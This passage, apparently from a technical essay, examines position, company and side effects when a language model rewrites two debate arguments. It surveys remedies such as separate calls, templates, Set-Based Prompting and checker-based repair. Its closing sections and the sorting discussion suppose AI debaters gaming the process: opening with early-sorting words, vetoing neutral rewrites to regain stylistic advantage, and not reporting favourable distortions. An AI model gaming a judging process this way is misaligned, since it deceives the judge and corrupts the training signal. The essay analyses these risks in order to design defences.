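Running each debate in both orders greatly reduces the number of debates needed, because differences between debates cancel. If each debate ran in only one order, with P first in half of them, and the gap between the sides had a standard deviation of 0.30 across debates, detecting an effect of 0.03 would take 784 debates.

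Repeating runs helps less than adding debates. If the variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 consists of 0.0081 from real differences between debates and 0.0144 from random variation between runs, running each order four times cuts the second part to 0.0036, and the required number falls from 196 debates to 102. But this takes 816 calls instead of 392. Repeats make sense mainly when debates take a lot of work to prepare, for instance because people have to list the claims by hand.

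The full design costs more:

| Condition | Calls per debate | Rewrites per debate |
|---|---|---|
| Four combinations of reading and writing order, each run twice | 8 | 16 |
| Each side alone, run twice | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 20 |

For 196 debates, this comes to 2,352 calls and 3,920 rewrites. The calls are cheap for short arguments, but people would need months to score that many rewrites claim by claim, so a model has to do most of the scoring.

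If the motions always give the opposing side the negations, the side effect will combine any bias against opposition with ordinary trouble handling "not". Wording half of the motions the other way, for example as "The city should continue to allow wood stoves", gives each side the negations equally often.

### Rebuttals refer back

Everything so far assumes that the arguments make sense in either order. Opening arguments usually do, but rebuttals don't. Suppose C replies to P's speech on wood stoves:

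> That figure is from 2019, and the second study she cites measured traffic, not stoves.

If the model reads C's rebuttal before P's speech, "that figure" and "the second study" refer to things it hasn't read yet. It reads both texts before it starts writing, so it may still work out what C meant. But if C's rewrite gets worse, the cause could be these out-of-order references and not C's place in the reading order as such.

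Models seem to rely on this thread. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B rank the arguments in a debate by strength and compared its ranking with one computed from a graph of which arguments attack or support which. They then shuffled the arguments without changing these relations. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, shuffling lowered the rank correlation from 0.45 to 0.34 on 19 online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*. The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied widely between shuffles and, with a plain prompt, the model did badly on the play in any order.

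The cleanest solution is to test only simultaneous openings, which the debaters write without seeing each other's text. Rebuttals can also be simultaneous if each replies only to the other side's opening. The experimenter can then swap the sides within each round, as long as both openings come before both rebuttals.

When the debate is strictly sequential, the experimenter can keep the reading order fixed and vary only the writing order. This design uses two of the four cells and still measures the writing effect, but it can't separate the reading effect from the side effect, because the same side always comes first in the input. In the invented four-cell scores, if the model always read P first, P would average 0.77 and C would average 0.83. The experimenter would see a side effect of 0.06 against P, although the model treats the sides identically.

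Having C open half of the debates would not fully solve this. The second speaker can reply to the first, so switching who opens would change the speeches as well as the order in which they are read.

An editor can also make the references explicit before the test, for example by changing "that figure" to "P's figure for the number of homes without other heating". Both sides' speeches then make sense in either order, but the results apply to the edited speeches, which are easier to rewrite than the originals.

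## Separate calls, fixed templates and other ways to remove order effects

A developer who finds a position effect could tell the model to treat both sides equally, but that instruction didn't reliably help in the parliamentary summaries. More dependable remedies change what the model reads or writes, and they differ in which effects they remove:

| Remedy | Position effect | Company effect | Side effect |
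|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite each side in its own call | None | None | Remains |
| Hide the order of the originals from the model | Reading order no longer matters, writing order does | Remains | Remains |
| Randomise the order | Balanced over many debates, not within one | Remains | Remains |
| Run both orders and keep each side's first-written version | Same place for both sides | Remains | Remains |
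| Check each rewrite against its original and repair it | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

### One call for each side

If the model rewrites each side in a separate call, the probability of the two rewrites is:

p(rA | a) × p(rB | b)

With separate calls, the model rewrites each side without seeing the other side's text, so neither the order of the texts nor the other text's presence can affect the rewrite. The model can still treat the two sides differently because of the positions they argue. In the invented scores for Lake Tessel, both sides score higher with separate calls, but the gap between them grows.

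The main drawback of separate calls is that the two rewrites may not match. The model might give exact figures for one side and a loose summary for the other, or write "algal count" in one call and "algae levels" in the other. The judge could then respond to the kind of difference the rewriter is meant to remove.

A template can restore some of the match, provided that the developer fixes it before seeing either argument. For Lake Tessel, it might have three slots, each with its own word budget:

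| Slot | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (up to 20 words) | The filter clearly caused the fall in algae. | The filter did not cause the fall in algae, though it may have helped a little. |
| Evidence (up to 50 words) | The town started the phosphorus filter in March 2024. By August the algal count at the outflow had fallen from 60,000 to 22,000 cells per millilitre. Phosphorus limits algal growth in this basin, and its concentration fell by 45 per cent over the same five months. | July 2024 was the coldest July in thirty years. The algae barely grow below 18 degrees, and the water stayed under 18 degrees for all but nine days that summer. In 2011, another cold year, the count dropped to 25,000 with no filter. |
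| Reply to the rival explanation (up to 30 words) | Temperature very likely had little effect. Lake Verrin, eleven kilometres away with no filter, had a fall of only 10 per cent in the same weather. | The filter stood idle for most of June while the town waited for a spare pump. |

These rewrites keep all seven claims on each side and are 80 and 75 words long, compared with 84 and 60 in the original example. The developer can also give both calls the same list of terms and the same sample rewrite on an unrelated topic. In a shared prompt, only the second rewrite has a finished example to follow.

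Templates can have side effects. Equal word budgets leave less room per point for an argument with ten short points than for one with four. The model may also invent something to fill an empty slot, so the prompt should allow "none" as an answer. A case made up mostly of objections may not fit the slots.

### A summariser that questions each document separately

The closest working system is *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4 to summarise about ten documents at a time on yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?". The system first plans a few topics. For each topic, a "moderator" call picks the relevant documents and writes a question for each. A separate "speaker" call for each chosen document then reads three passages from it and lists facts that support yes or no. The system files these facts in an outline under fixed headings, and a final call turns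 the outline into a summary.

Balepur and colleagues measured coverage as the share of documents that the summary cites. For balance, they compared the cited documents with an even split between yes and no:

imbalance = y × ln(2y) + n × ln(2n)

Here y and n are the shares of cited documents on each side. The score is 0 for an even split, 0.13 for three to one, and 0.69 if all the documents are on one side. The results for three-paragraph summaries of 290 sets of web pages were:

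| Method | Documents cited in summary (%) | Documents cited per paragraph (%) | Imbalance of summary | Imbalance per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 52 | 26 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 82 | 37 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| MoDS, one final call per topic | 90 | 61 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Summarising each document separately made the whole summary as balanced as the full system did. The outline and tailored questions mainly improved the individual paragraphs. Results were similar on 183 further sets from a debating website.

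Balepur and colleagues tested the separate speaker calls by replacing them with a single prompt that contained the passages from every document. The share of documents represented under each topic of the outline fell from 79 to 47 per cent on the web pages and from 78 to 46 per cent on the debating set. The average number of points per remaining document fell much less, from 3.61 to 3.28 and from 3.36 to 3.30. A two-sided rewriter can't leave out a side, so these smaller losses, of about 9 and 2 per cent, are a better guide to how much separate calls might help. The experiment did not vary the order of the documents, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from a document's position and how much from sharing a prompt with other documents.

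It also gives a reason not to make templates too rigid. When the moderator stopped tailoring its questions to each document, the total number of points under each topic fell by 9 per cent on the web pages and 13 per cent on the debating set. A debate template could similarly miss points that don't fit its slots, so an "anything else" slot may be worth the extra words.

Counting citations can't show whether each argument survived intact. The final call also processes the outline in some order, which could reintroduce a position effect. A debate rewriter doesn't need that last step, because the judge can read the two separate rewrites.

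### Hiding the order of the originals

Sometimes the model has to process both arguments together, for instance to use the same terms for the same things. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes Set-Based Prompting, a method that lets a model process several texts without any information about their order. It makes two changes while the model runs and does not alter the trained weights.

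Set-Based Prompting first changes the position numbers. Suppose the opening instructions take up positions 1 to 50, Side A's argument has 100 tokens and Side B's has 90. Normally Side A would occupy positions 51 to 150 and Side B 151 to 240. With the change, both arguments start at 51, and the text that follows them starts at 151, right after the longer one ends.

The second change is to the attention mask, which now stops tokens in one argument from attending to tokens in the other. Text after both arguments can still attend to both. Attention sums contributions from earlier tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So when neither the mask nor the position numbers depend on which argument came first, swapping the arguments leaves the output unchanged. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove this for any number of texts. Labeling the texts with numbers breaks the guarantee because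 the numbers reintroduce the order. Labels such as "Birch" and "Maple" preserve it if each label stays with its argument when the arguments are swapped.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of addition. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the same two changes to small models that read images and text. In ordinary 16-bit precision, one model gave the same answer in all 24 orders on 93 per cent of 75 questions, up from 49 per cent without the changes. With 32-bit precision, it reached 100 per cent. In a long rewrite, a small rounding difference could change one word and then everything after it.

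Estimates of how much Set-Based Prompting reduces accuracy differ widely. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models with up to 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about common sense. For all but one, accuracy with the method fell between the share of questions the model normally got right in both of two orders and the share it got right in at least one. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses with Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, the model's average accuracy fell from 65.5 to 31.6 per cent, not far above guessing. When it had to find an answer among ten documents, it scored 42.5 per cent, compared with 50 to 55 per cent normally. With thirty documents, it scored 14.1 per cent, compared with more than 51 per cent normally.

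Part of the disagreement may come from the format. McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed the option letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, while Yoon and colleagues had the model choose a letter. The steep losses with more documents suggest that the loss might be smaller with two texts than with ten. Neither experiment measured how well a model rewrites an argument.

Training can recover accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on prompts in this format. The trained models answered more questions correctly in this format than they had originally answered correctly in at least one of two orders. Accuracy improved only when the training rewarded a clear gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones, and ordinary training on the correct answer reduced it.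 A rewriting task has no ready-made list of wrong answers, so a developer would have to produce flawed rewrites for comparison.

A much simpler way to get the same output in either order is to sort the arguments by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, before the model reads them. *DeciForm* (2026) points out that the model then receives the same sequence however the texts arrive. Sorting makes the result consistent but doesn't make it fair. Side A's argument about Lake Tessel begins with "The" and Side B's with "They", so Side A's would always come first. A side-swap test would show no change, even though Side A would keep any advantage of going first. Debaters in training might even learn to open with words that sort early.

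### The second rewrite still follows the first

Set-Based Prompting removes the order in which the model reads the sides, but not the order in which it writes. If braces mark texts without an order, the probability of the output is:

p(rA | {a, b}) × p(rB | {a, b}, rA)

In the implementation by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, each new token can depend on the whole input and everything the model has written so far, so Side A's finished rewrite can still influence Side B's.

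The developer could use two calls, each containing both unordered originals and asking for only one rewrite. This would remove the writing order as well, leaving the company effect and the side effect. But it requires control over the model's attention, which providers of closed models don't normally offer. If the developer is making two calls anyway, giving each call only one argument is easier and also removes the company effect.

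### Random order and the limits of averaging

Randomising the order is easy, and it is useful when many debates form one dataset, for example to train debaters. Each side then comes first in about half of the debates, so training doesn't systematically reward the proposing side for its position. Assigning each order to exactly half of the debates removes any imbalance left by chance.

In any single debate, though, one side still has the better place, so averaging over many debates doesn't help someone who relies on the verdict of one. Randomising the order also doesn't restore claims lost in the rewrite. If the model mostly drops subtle or heavily qualified points from the side it places second, both debaters will learn in training to avoid making such points.

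Where a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, averaging can remove the effect from a single case. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) gives the formula, which for two orders is:

average probability of an answer = ½ × (probability in one order + probability in the other)

Every run uses the same list of answers, so a developer can add the probabilities, just as they can count votes over several orders. Two finished rewrites share no such list, so they cannot be averaged. One version of Side B's argument might keep the idle pump and drop the cold July, while the other does the reverse. A model could merge the two versions, but it would have to read them in some order. A developer with access to next-token probabilities could instead average them across the two reading orders at each step to produce one text. This doubles the computation and is another untested idea for debate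 rewriting.

### Keeping each side's first-written version

Another possibility is to run both orders and keep only the rewrite that comes first in each. The judge then receives Side A's rewrite from the run where the model read and wrote A first, and Side B's from the run where it read and wrote B first:

p(rA | a, b) × p(rB | b, a)

This is an inference from how these models work, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. Both sides get the same input and output positions, and neither rewrite follows another. The developer can stop each run after the first rewrite, so it costs about as much as separate calls. Both originals are still in the context, which may help the model choose common terms but also lets the opponent's claims leak into the rewrite.

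In the invented scores for Lake Tessel, the kept versions have recall of 0.90 and 0.80. The gap of 0.10 is the side effect alone. That holds because the total fidelity of the two orders is the same. In general, with P and C for the proposing and opposing sides:

P first − C first = side effect + order effect

In the earlier example, the model keeps more of both sides' claims when P comes first. The average position and side effects are both zero, but using the version of each side written when it came first would give P nine claims and C eight. Giving both sides first place is therefore fair only if it helps them equally.

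The model can't use either rewrite as an example for the other, so the two may differ in length and level of detail, as with separate calls. The same template would help.

### Checking and repairing each rewrite

The remedies so far change how the model produces a rewrite. A developer can also correct the finished rewrite. Correction can address a fault whatever its cause, so it is the only approach here that can reduce a side effect.

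In one method, a model lists the claims in each original before any rewriting, using a separate call for each side. After the rewriting, a checker looks for every listed claim, along with its figures, negations and degree of confidence, and for any claims in the rewrite that aren't on the list. For Side B's first rewrite about Lake Tessel, the checker should report omissions such as the idle pump and additions such as the borrowed claim about phosphorus. The rewriter then fixes these faults in a call that contains only Side B's texts.

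The checker can make mistakes too, and it may make more of them on one side. If it is the same model as the rewriter, it may overlook the kinds of change that the rewriter tends to make. Repair also depends on the length limit. Side B's rewrite was only 60 words long and had room for the missing details, but under a tighter limit, restoring one claim would mean cutting another.

Alternatively, each debater can be shown its own rewrite and asked to approve it. A debater has a strong reason to notice when its best point has disappeared, and it may understand its argument better than a checker does. It has much less reason to report a change that helps it, such as "very likely" becoming "certainly", so the opponent or a neutral checker has to look for additions and exaggerations.

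The more serious objection is that debaters may use their power to approve rewrites to regain a stylistic advantage. Side B could reject every calm version until the rewriter restored some of B's mockery, claiming each time that the plain wording weakened its case. The more persuasive debater would win more of these disputes, which the judge never sees, and training on verdicts would reward it for doing so.

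Stricter rules can limit this. Each objection would have to quote a sentence from the original and name the claim, figure or qualification that the rewrite lost or changed. The debater couldn't propose new wording, both sides would get the same number of objections, and a separate checker would decide each one without knowing which side was first. Some disputes would still be hard to settle, because tone and content overlap. When Side A writes that the filter "clearly" caused the fall, the word expresses both confidence, which the rewriter should keep, and emphasis, which it should perhaps remove.
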